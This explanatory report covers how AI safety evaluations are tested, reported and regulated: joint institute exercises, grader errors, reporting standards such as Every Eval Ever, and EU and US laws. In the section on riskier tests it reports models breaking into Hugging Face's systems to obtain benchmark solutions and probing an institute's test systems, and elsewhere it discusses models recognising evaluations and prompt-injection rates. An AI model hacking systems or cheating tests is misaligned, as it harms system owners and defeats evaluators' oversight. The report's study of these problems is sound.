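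## Independent and joint tests of safety claims

Anyone can download GSM8K and check a developer's score on it. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests behind a developer's claim that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon. The questions are often secret because they could help an attacker or end up in training data. The developer may have tested a version of the model that has no safeguards and isn't available to the public. Some of the evidence may come from an uplift study, and repeating one means finding new participants with similar skills, because the original ones have already practised the task.

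Many safety claims are also claims that a model lacks an ability, which is hard to prove. One success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure may be due to a weak prompt, a missing tool or bad luck. If a model fails a hacking task in all ten attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that chance would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the true chance is 1%, all ten attempts will fail about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. More attempts reduce the role of luck, but not the effect of using the same weak prompt each time.

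### Three institutes, one model

Government institutes have studied how much a test's result depends on who runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran three joint testing exercises before publishing a best-practice guide in July 2026. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are nine countries and the European Union, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute.

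For the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, so neither secrecy nor access was a problem. On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to output limits and how their programs extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

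The UK and US had reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points. These match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 questions, which don't account for differences in settings, so the margins did not indicate that a 6.5-point gap was possible.

The institutes also got different results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and higher is better:

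| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

This time the gap arose because the US team had deliberately spent more time improving its prompt, not because of a fault. The UK's score is a better guide to what a user gets from a plain request, while the US score is a better guide to what the model can do when someone makes an effort. The US score matters more for a dangerous ability, but it is only a lower bound, because another team might have found a better prompt.

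### A grader that missed half the failures

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on them. A third language model graded the answers, and experts in each language then checked its grades.

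In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that safety in other languages was usually within 10 to 15 points of English, but some gaps were much larger. In its own tests, Japan's institute found that prompt injections (instructions meant to override the model's original ones) succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

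The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. Even a modest rate of disagreement can hide a serious problem, as the Japanese team's figures for one set of prompts show:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
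| Unacceptable answers that the automated grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers that it missed | 40 | 19 |

The automated grader agreed with the human graders on whether an answer was acceptable 90% of the time for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2, and it never rejected an answer that they accepted. But it missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers. A developer who relied on this grader would have reported a failure rate of 10% for Model 1 instead of 20%. The most common reason for disagreement across languages was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The true gap may be wider, because the human graders could see the automated grades, which may have influenced them.

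Translation changed some of the tests. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a much more innocent request to "copy" it. The Cantonese graders applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired, so complying with a prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation was legal. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture and agreeing in advance on how to grade borderline answers.

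The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, for which members agreed on prompts and software before they started. This made the review faster than in the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Agents in faulty environments

The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. Two language models graded the agents' actions as well as their final answers. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, agents sometimes began a harmful task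 and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed them for starting, but the automated graders sometimes passed them because they hadn't finished.

These pass rates reflect both safety and skill, since an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using the tools incorrectly. Low skill can also make an agent look safer. On the tasks about sensitive information, the weaker agent's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi answers suspects that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

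In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), with ten attempts per task. The institutes then varied the settings:

- Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success. The agents usually found a way around a missing tool, but used far more tokens.
- Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped, even though one model, labelled E, had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. It had mostly been repeating itself.
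- Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by 39% but hardly affected the other model, F. (The closing summary swaps the two models.)

Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. With only one attempt per task, the institutes would have missed some tasks that the models could solve.

Some failures came from faults in the test environment rather than a lack of ability. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that an ordinary browser could reach but the test machine couldn't. Both models failed that task on all ten attempts, so someone who saw only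 the scores would have concluded that neither had the skill.

The institutes learned a lot about method from the exercises, but little about whether developers' claims about their leading models are true. The exercises relied largely on public tests and open models. Seah and colleagues also identify their models only by letters, so outsiders can't repeat the runs. Korea and Singapore have since tested for data leaks in more realistic office and customer-service tasks (Singapore AISI, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

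### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements. Which models look more reliable depends on how heavily a test penalises refusals compared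 with errors.

A competitor has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them. But each company had designed its tests mainly for its own models, which made direct comparisons difficult. Neither tried to reproduce the other's published scores, so the exercise couldn't show whether those scores were correct. The models were already on the market, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

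### What developers document

When outsiders can't run a test, they have to rely on the developer's description. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test works, how testers tried to elicit the ability, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as the separate criteria for human and automated grading.

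Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all contributed to the standard, then used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each test met at least partly. One o3 test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

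Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. None gave example questions, a full account of how the testers had tried to elicit the ability, or a specific statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

Missing details can change how a result looks. The o3 report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the test's creator, later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests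 and possibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the low counts don't mean they ignored it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Two of the researchers scored most tests independently, and the team let the companies comment before settling the results. Still, three reports from spring 2025 can't show how well developers document their tests now. The standard also measures how fully a developer describes a test, so a weak test can score well. Its first version doesn't cover uplift studies or red teaming, in which people search for ways to make a model cause harm.

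### Less time and riskier tests

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in the time available. Harder tests can also be expensive to build. One evaluation company wanted to base a harder hacking test on unpublished security flaws, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

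Developers give outside testers access to their models voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". A tester who depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to be careful about criticising the current one, though this doesn't mean that testers hide bad results.

Testing has also become dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during a safety test, apparently to get the solution to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI reports a less serious incident during a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's own test systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no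 damage.

Such behaviour makes a score hard to interpret, because a model that obtains the answer this way hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though it may have shown a more worrying one. The behaviour also weakens the case for testing only just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model could already do harm inside the company. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since it happened before any public release.

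### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave similarly in real use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results a less reliable guide to that behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the UK institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, so reading its answers would rarely have revealed that it knew. In December 2026 the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

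The 96% and the 80% measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 96% also doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model that suspected a test in nearly every real conversation might behave the same way there. Evaluators would need to know how often the suspicion arises in ordinary use and whether behaviour changes with it. Until they do, good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is more informative, because it occurred even though the model may have suspected it was being tested.

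Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings, to deal with this problem. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the argument is sound, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether an unstated suspicion affected them.

### Secrecy and trust

According to UK AISI, members of the international network agree that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but what to share about dangerous abilities is still an open question. Full publication would sometimes be reckless, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could teach others to do the same.

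However, developers usually withhold much more than they need to keep secret. A developer can safely publish the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of attempts, the margin of error and the experts' scores. It can also state before the test which results would lead it to treat the model as dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with the sensitive parts removed, and note that OpenAI did this in 2024. A single question reveals little and can hardly contaminate a whole benchmark.

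A developer can give a trusted evaluator, such as a government institute, the full questions, the methods used to elicit the ability being tested, the complete logs and a version of the model without safeguards. The evaluator then states publicly whether the work was sound. Under the STREAM standard, a developer that leaves out a sensitive detail still gets credit for that detail if a third party vouches for it in this way.

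A sceptic could still ask who chose the evaluator, how many days it had, and whether it was free to publish an unfavourable result. If the claim is that a model lacks an ability, the sceptic should also ask for evidence that the test could have detected that ability. The evaluator could provide this by running the same test on a model known to have the ability, or by having a person complete each task in the same environment. The second check would have exposed the wrong file name and the unreachable download in the hacking exercises.

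It is also reasonable to ask for a second evaluator, who works separately at first and then compares logs with the first. In 2024 Singapore's institute was competent and independent and had full access to the model, but its first GSM8K score was still more than six points too low. The error was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test.

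## Shared formats, reporting cards and standards

The UK, US and Singaporean institutes found the fault in Singapore's GSM8K score by comparing code and logs. Such comparisons are quicker when everyone records runs in the same format, and several groups have proposed a shared format. The EvalEval Coalition went further than most by also building software to fill in its forms and creating a public collection of the results.

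### The coalition and its projects

Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the EvalEval Coalition. Its organisers first held workshops on how to evaluate AI's effects on society, and their list of impacts is now a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook on Generative AI*. The current projects began with the 2024 NeurIPS workshop. The coalition now has more than 500 members and three working groups, for research, infrastructure and organisation.

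Much of the work depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit results or propose changes to the software. In 2026 the coalition ran a shared task in which participants converted evaluation results into its format and could earn co-authorship of a paper.

The main projects build on one another. Every Eval Ever stores results with any known settings. Auto-BenchmarkCards, which extends a format from IBM and the University of Notre Dame, describes the benchmarks. Evaluation Cards combines the other two with public information about models and displays the result on a website, but runs no tests of its own. Researchers can then use the collected data, as Akhtar and colleagues did to study benchmark saturation.

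Hugging Face hosts the repository and the website, employs some of the organisers, and publishes leaderboards whose results are in the collection. The rules for Evaluation Cards require maintainers to declare an interest when a proposal affects their employer's models or benchmarks.

### How a result becomes a record

The Every Eval Ever format launched in February 2026. Batzner and colleagues collected comments from about 150 people on what it should contain, and included a field only if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to report it in future.

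A record has five blocks:

1. The source block names whoever produced the result and gives their relationship to the model's developer. It also states whether the result comes from a test run or from a document, such as a paper.
2. The model block identifies the model and the online service or local inference engine that ran it.
3. The configuration block holds settings such as temperature and the output limit. For agents, it can also list the tools and the limits on the run.
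4. The results block gives each score with its metric, the possible range and whether higher is better. A toxicity score of 0.31 means something very different from a coding score of 0.31.
5. An optional companion file holds the item-level data: each prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the mark. For an agent it can contain the full sequence of actions.

Batzner and colleagues required only a few fields and left temperature optional, because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

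Contributors rarely have to fill in a record by hand, because converters read the logs of three harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's harness, and Inspect AI, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops. HELM's converter has to combine several files because HELM stores prompts, settings and scores separately. Inspect's converter can replace a vague model name with a dated version if the log shows which version answered.

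Conversion can also introduce errors. If an item in EleutherAI's logs has no numeric score, the converter scores it zero and marks the answer wrong. An analyst could then mistake a logging failure for a model error, which makes this a poor default for a project that promises never to guess missing values.

A program then checks that the required fields are present and that every entry has the right type. It also warns about likely duplicates, and a maintainer reviews the submission. These checks catch a missing metric but not a false score, because the program does not rerun the test.

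Accepted records are permanent. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record and links it to the old one. Maintainers can label a faulty record as retracted, but they don't delete it, because someone may already have used it in an analysis.

The maintainers keep conflicting results as separate records. For example, LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, each have a record that names the harness. If the parties agree on the facts but dispute which run is right, the maintainers mark the record as disputed without choosing a run. Readers can see from the records that the harnesses differed, but they have to examine the code to learn why the difference mattered.

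### A worked example

The record below is adapted from one that Reuel and colleagues reproduce. Writer, an AI company, tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. A blank means that the contributor does not know the setting.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Writer, Inc. (third party) |
| Date of the test | 18 April 2026 |
| Model | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking |
| Inference engine | SGLang, version blank |
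| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Questions | GPQA Diamond, from a named copy on Hugging Face |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Score | 0.843434… |
| Temperature | blank |
| Output limit | blank |
| Item-level file | none |

A reader can now tell that someone other than the developer ran the test, and can download the same questions. The reader can also work out the size of the test from the score, because 0.843434… is exactly 167/198. This helps because the benchmark description that Evaluation Cards attaches covers the full GPQA set of 448 questions. With 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.843 × 0.157/198), or 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 89%.

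A reader can't assume that the blank temperature means zero or the model's default, and so can't tell whether a second run would give the same answers. The blank output limit is a bigger concern for a model that reasons at length, because some of the 31 wrong answers may have been cut off before they reached a conclusion. Item-level data would show whether this happened and would also allow a paired comparison with another model.

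Even if every blank were filled in, the reader would not know whether Writer ran the test once or several times, or whether outsiders can obtain its harness. The record is enough to show that the model does far better than guessing, but not that it beats a rival by three points.

### The basis of Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues reviewed earlier advice on AI evaluation to decide what a good report should contain. They found 748 candidate papers from 2020 to 2025, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers classified the recommendations separately and agreed closely (about 0.87 to 0.90 on the single-label categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The resulting framework has five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication.

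The website covers only part of this framework. It leaves out decisions that rarely appear in published documents, such as pilot runs and changes made during a test. A thorough evaluation can therefore look the same on the site as a careless one that published the same details.

The researchers also interviewed practitioners between February and April 2026. The paper says 10 in some places and 12 in others, but 12 is probably right because the table of participants has 12 rows. Technical evaluators mostly worried about whether they could reproduce a result, while policy staff wanted to know who had produced it and what they could conclude from it. Participants generally liked the tool. But the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, and seven of the 12 worked in North America, so the praise is weak evidence that the tool would suit other users.

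### From a benchmark family to a metric

Evaluation Cards places every score on a path with up to five levels:

- The family groups related benchmarks, such as the different versions of SWE-bench.
- The composite is a collection that someone presents together, such as the Artificial Analysis index. Not every benchmark belongs to one.
- The benchmark is a single test with its own dataset and scoring method.
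- The split is a part of the benchmark, such as the algebra problems.
- The metric is the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

For example, one HELM record for a version of GPT-4o contains an average score of 0.634 and scores on five benchmarks, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro. The software splits this record into six results. It places the MMLU-Pro score alongside other organisations' results on that benchmark, and labels the average as a summary so that nobody mistakes it for a sixth benchmark.

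The levels are not always clear-cut. The paper treats MMLU-Pro as a benchmark, while Reuel and colleagues' quickstart guide gives it as an example of a composite. Misclassification matters because the assigned level determines which scores the website compares.

### The four signals

The website calculates four signals from the records. The first, reproducibility, depends on whether a record contains the settings someone would need to repeat the run. The rule has changed since June, when it required only temperature and an output limit for most tests. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight items:

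| Item | Runs it applies to |
|---|---|
| Harness | All |
| Harness version | All |
| Test set | All |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature | All except those scored from token probabilities |
| Output limit | All except those scored from token probabilities |
| Reasoning budget | Runs with reasoning |
| Handling of long contexts | Agent runs |
| Number of attempts | Agent runs |

A result gets a warning if any applicable item is missing. The Writer record would get one because it omits its decoding settings and output limit. The new rule is fairer to tests that need neither, such as Berkeley's version of MMLU.

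But the software skips the two items for agents if nothing in the record indicates that the test involved an agent. An evaluator who names the scaffold but not the number of attempts therefore gets a warning that one who mentions neither may avoid. A single field is also enough to satisfy an item, so a record that lists another decoding setting can pass without listing a temperature.

The rule still does not cover the random seed, the hardware, the inference engine or the wording of the prompt. The coalition's guide for developers recommends publishing seeds and prompts, but doing so does not affect the warning. Passing the check means only that the listed details are available, not that anyone has repeated the test.

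Completeness is the average score across a benchmark's 28 documentation fields. Most fields score 0 or 1, but a field with two of its four parts filled in scores 0.5. The highest completeness in November 2026 was 93%, equivalent to 26 full fields out of 28. The software checks whether a field has content, so a vague list of limitations can count as much as a careful one.

Provenance shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced a score, and whether anyone else has reported one. It relies on what contributors state about their relationship to the developer. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark, taken from an IBM catalogue, but these don't affect any score. The coalition's guide for policymakers warns that a missing safety result is not evidence of safety.

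The last signal, comparability, flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. The software compares scores from different setups used by one party and scores from different parties. In November, 475 of 2,761 eligible groups (17%) had scores that differed across setups by more than the threshold.

Chance can trigger the flag even when the setup is the same. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 119 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, but has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 79 right. Its scores on two identical runs would differ by more than five points about 13% of the time. On a test as long as MMLU, a 4-point gap would be far too large to be chance under similar conditions, but the rule would not flag it. A better rule would use the number of questions and the variation between repeated runs, where the record contains them.

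The published formula is also unclear about who counts as a party. Read literally, it averages the scores of all third parties together, which would hide disagreements among them. The software evidently does something else, because the researchers give an example of a disagreement between two third parties, Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact.

### One score or several

Readers can choose between a research view, which lists each result with its settings, and the default summary view, which uses plain language. For example, the summary replaces a list of missing fields with a statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

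The summary view also reduces several reported scores to their median. With two scores, the median is halfway between them, so for LLaMA 65B on MMLU it would be 56.25%, which neither harness produced. This partly undoes the benefit of storing conflicting results separately. Showing the range beside the median would be an easy improvement.

The rules can change, so anyone who quotes a figure from the site should give the date. A change to a signal is supposed to start with a written proposal and a 21-day comment period. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* still gives developers the older advice to report the settings that the June rule checked.

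### Scores on model pages

Hugging Face introduced its own system, Community Evals, in the same month as Every Eval Ever. A benchmark's owner registers it with instructions for running it in Inspect AI. Anyone can then propose a score for any model, and accepted scores appear on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. A badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from someone else or has been independently verified.

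It requires much less information than Every Eval Ever. A score needs only a dataset, a task and a value, and a link to the source is optional. A model's author can also reject a proposed score or hide it from the model's page, whereas Every Eval Ever keeps unfavourable results permanently.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face model pages, with a link to the full record. The tool checks for conflicting scores first and submits nothing until the user approves. So far it supports four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam.

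The coalition also gives a checkmark to organisations that submit through their official Hugging Face accounts. The checkmark confirms where the numbers came from but does not mean that anyone has verified them.

### Stating the plan in advance

Even a complete record can't reveal that the evaluator published only the best of several runs. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of eight scores would be about 2.1 points too high on average.

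To preregister a test, the evaluator deposits a dated plan beforehand that specifies the model, the questions, the number of runs and the analysis. Readers can then compare the plan with the report. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have proposed a preregistration protocol for AI evaluation called PREP-Eval.

An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities could preregister a plan privately and release a safe version later. A developer can undermine preregistration by quietly running the test first, so it is most convincing when an outsider runs the test or when the evaluator registers before getting access to the model.

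### Guidance for evaluators

Governments have mostly published advice on how to run a test. For example, the International Network's guide of July 2026 includes early checks that can expose a faulty setup before the evaluator has spent the whole budget, whereas a reporting form would only record the problem afterwards.

NIST's January 2026 draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers similar topics, from choosing objectives and benchmarks to running the test and reporting the results. Reuel and colleagues cite it under the title of a different NIST draft, AI 800-1, on the misuse of AI models.

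The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, focuses on the relationship between outside evaluators and developers. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The developer has to help meet these conditions, since it controls access to the model. The conditions also matter for interpreting a third-party label in Every Eval Ever, because the label does not show who paid for the work or whether the developer could block publication.

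These efforts complement one another, so an evaluator could follow NIST's advice, register the plan, work under AEF-1 and publish a record in Every Eval Ever. The STREAM standard lists further details to report for evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological abilities.

### Will anyone fill in the forms?

Detailed reporting forms take time to complete. Shimorina and Belz (2022), who designed a datasheet for experiments with human raters, called the effort it requires "substantial". Reuel and colleagues say developers have not widely adopted earlier forms that had to be filled in by hand.

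The coalition's answer is to import results automatically. This has worked for scores, but less well for settings, which many sources leave out and some importers ignore.

Automatic import also saves small groups work, but only if they use one of the supported harnesses. A university team with its own scripts has to write a converter or enter the data itself. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that more metadata could particularly benefit small model providers. That is plausible, because a little-known developer gains more from a score that others can check. But the benefit depends on readers rewarding good documentation, and most leaderboards still rank models by score alone.

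The burden also falls on the maintainers of Evaluation Cards, who are volunteers. If fewer than two remain active, the project will provide only essential fixes. A modest server can rebuild the whole collection in under 20 minutes, but people have to review submissions and match names, and that work grows with the collection.

### Good records of bad tests

A developer could fill in every field and present the result as proof of a sound evaluation. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call "safetywashing", and respond that the site gives no grades or pass marks. But the site does show percentages, and readers will probably treat 93% as better than 40%. Its guide for developers also presents the signals as a checklist for improvement.

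The checklist is still useful if it leads a developer to publish a previously secret harness version. Gaming becomes a problem when entries pass the software's checks without helping readers. Maintainers could reduce it by having people examine a random sample of records and by trying to rerun a few.

More information also doesn't make an invalid test valid. Even if a record of a BBQ result contained every prompt, answer and setting, accuracy would still depend heavily on reading and reasoning. Supporters of shared formats can reply that item-level data helps researchers discover such problems, which is a good reason to value the fifth block of a record more than a high completeness score. But most of the decisions that make a test valid come before the run, and a results format can't improve them.

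### Too many standards

These formats are meant to end confusion, but their growing number could bring it back. Reuel and colleagues compare Evaluation Cards with 15 earlier tools and formats. *EvalCards*, a separate proposal for "Evaluation Disclosure Cards", has almost the same name, and its first author, Ruchira Dhar, also contributed to Evaluation Cards. Pattnayak and Bhatia have since added ReproEvalCard, which specifies the minimum needed to reproduce tests of systems that use a language model in several steps.

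Every Eval Ever reduces this problem by translating between formats, so harness developers can keep their own. Translation works well for a score or a temperature, but less well for concepts that formats define differently, such as an attempt or a test set. Specialised standards are also useful, because a biological-weapons test raises questions that a mathematics benchmark does not. It would help most if all standards used the same names for the basic fields and added their own fields only where necessary.

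### Who has adopted them

The coalition's collection has grown since June 2026. Evaluation Cards listed 93 benchmark families in November, up from 62 in the June paper. The link with Hugging Face also puts the records on its model pages, where many people choose open models. Reuel and colleagues report continuing contact with the US and UK government institutes, but this does not show that the institutes have adopted the coalition's work.

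There is little sign that leading developers take part. In May, the repository listed 27 source organisations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not among them. Of the roughly 230,000 rows, 108 were attributed to Google DeepMind and 261 to ByteDance's Seed team, possibly from benchmarks they publish.

By November, 8% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations on the website were labelled first-party. The label describes who ran the test, not who submitted the result, so a volunteer who copies a score from a company's report also creates a first-party record.

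It would be better evidence if a leading developer released a new model with complete records of its main tests, including the settings and the least favorable results. The format and converters already exist, and developers have the logs. When test questions are sensitive, developers could still publish the settings and withhold the item-level file. The main obstacle is therefore more likely to be unwillingness than cost.

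## Evaluation results in laws and release decisions

Laws can make developers publish records they would otherwise keep private. Laws can also attach consequences to test results, for example by requiring stronger safeguards for a model that does well on dangerous tasks.

Tests play a fairly small part in deciding which models the strictest rules cover. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission can also use benchmark results to designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

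Two American proposals instead base their thresholds on computing and money. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place extra duties on the developers that spend the most, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

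The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to check than the model's abilities and isn't affected by badly run tests, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), lets officials raise the computing thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the law would miss those models.

Buyers are mostly free to choose their own tests. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns that evaluations developers use to improve a model can't also show that its abilities work, because the model has in effect trained for the test. A company buying a customer-service agent would learn more from trying the agent on the company's past cases.

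### European rules on test quality

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The safety chapter of the Act's code of practice describes what makes a protocol sound, which the Act itself does not explain. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

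The chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a fault in the setup, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test.

Testers also have to try as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out a dangerous ability. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but some outside testers told Axios that they now get only days.

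Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as another that has already gone through the process or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. A developer has to rely on tests to argue that two models are similarly safe, so a poor test could help it avoid an outside check.

The developer sends its results to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will reliably expose only common faults. A fault that affects 40% of the answers has a 92% chance of appearing in at least one of the five, but a fault that affects 10% has a 41% chance. The public usually gets at most a summary.

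The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more.

### American rules on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, assess models against them and use outside evaluators. They must also summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new model. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said developers would face fines for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. It also said the requirements formalise what it and many other leading developers already did.

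The law therefore mostly makes developers keep their promises. A developer can comply by promising one short test, running it and accurately reporting the result, but may be breaking the law if it promises ten careful tests and completes nine. This gives developers a reason to promise less, though a weak framework is open to public criticism.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published frameworks, and it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The rules treat the quality of a test quite differently:

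| Rule | Main duties concerning tests | Does it regulate test quality? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Valid and reproducible evaluations, usually with outside testers | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and summaries of results | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework | No, mainly disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and have an annual audit | Only as far as the auditor examines it |
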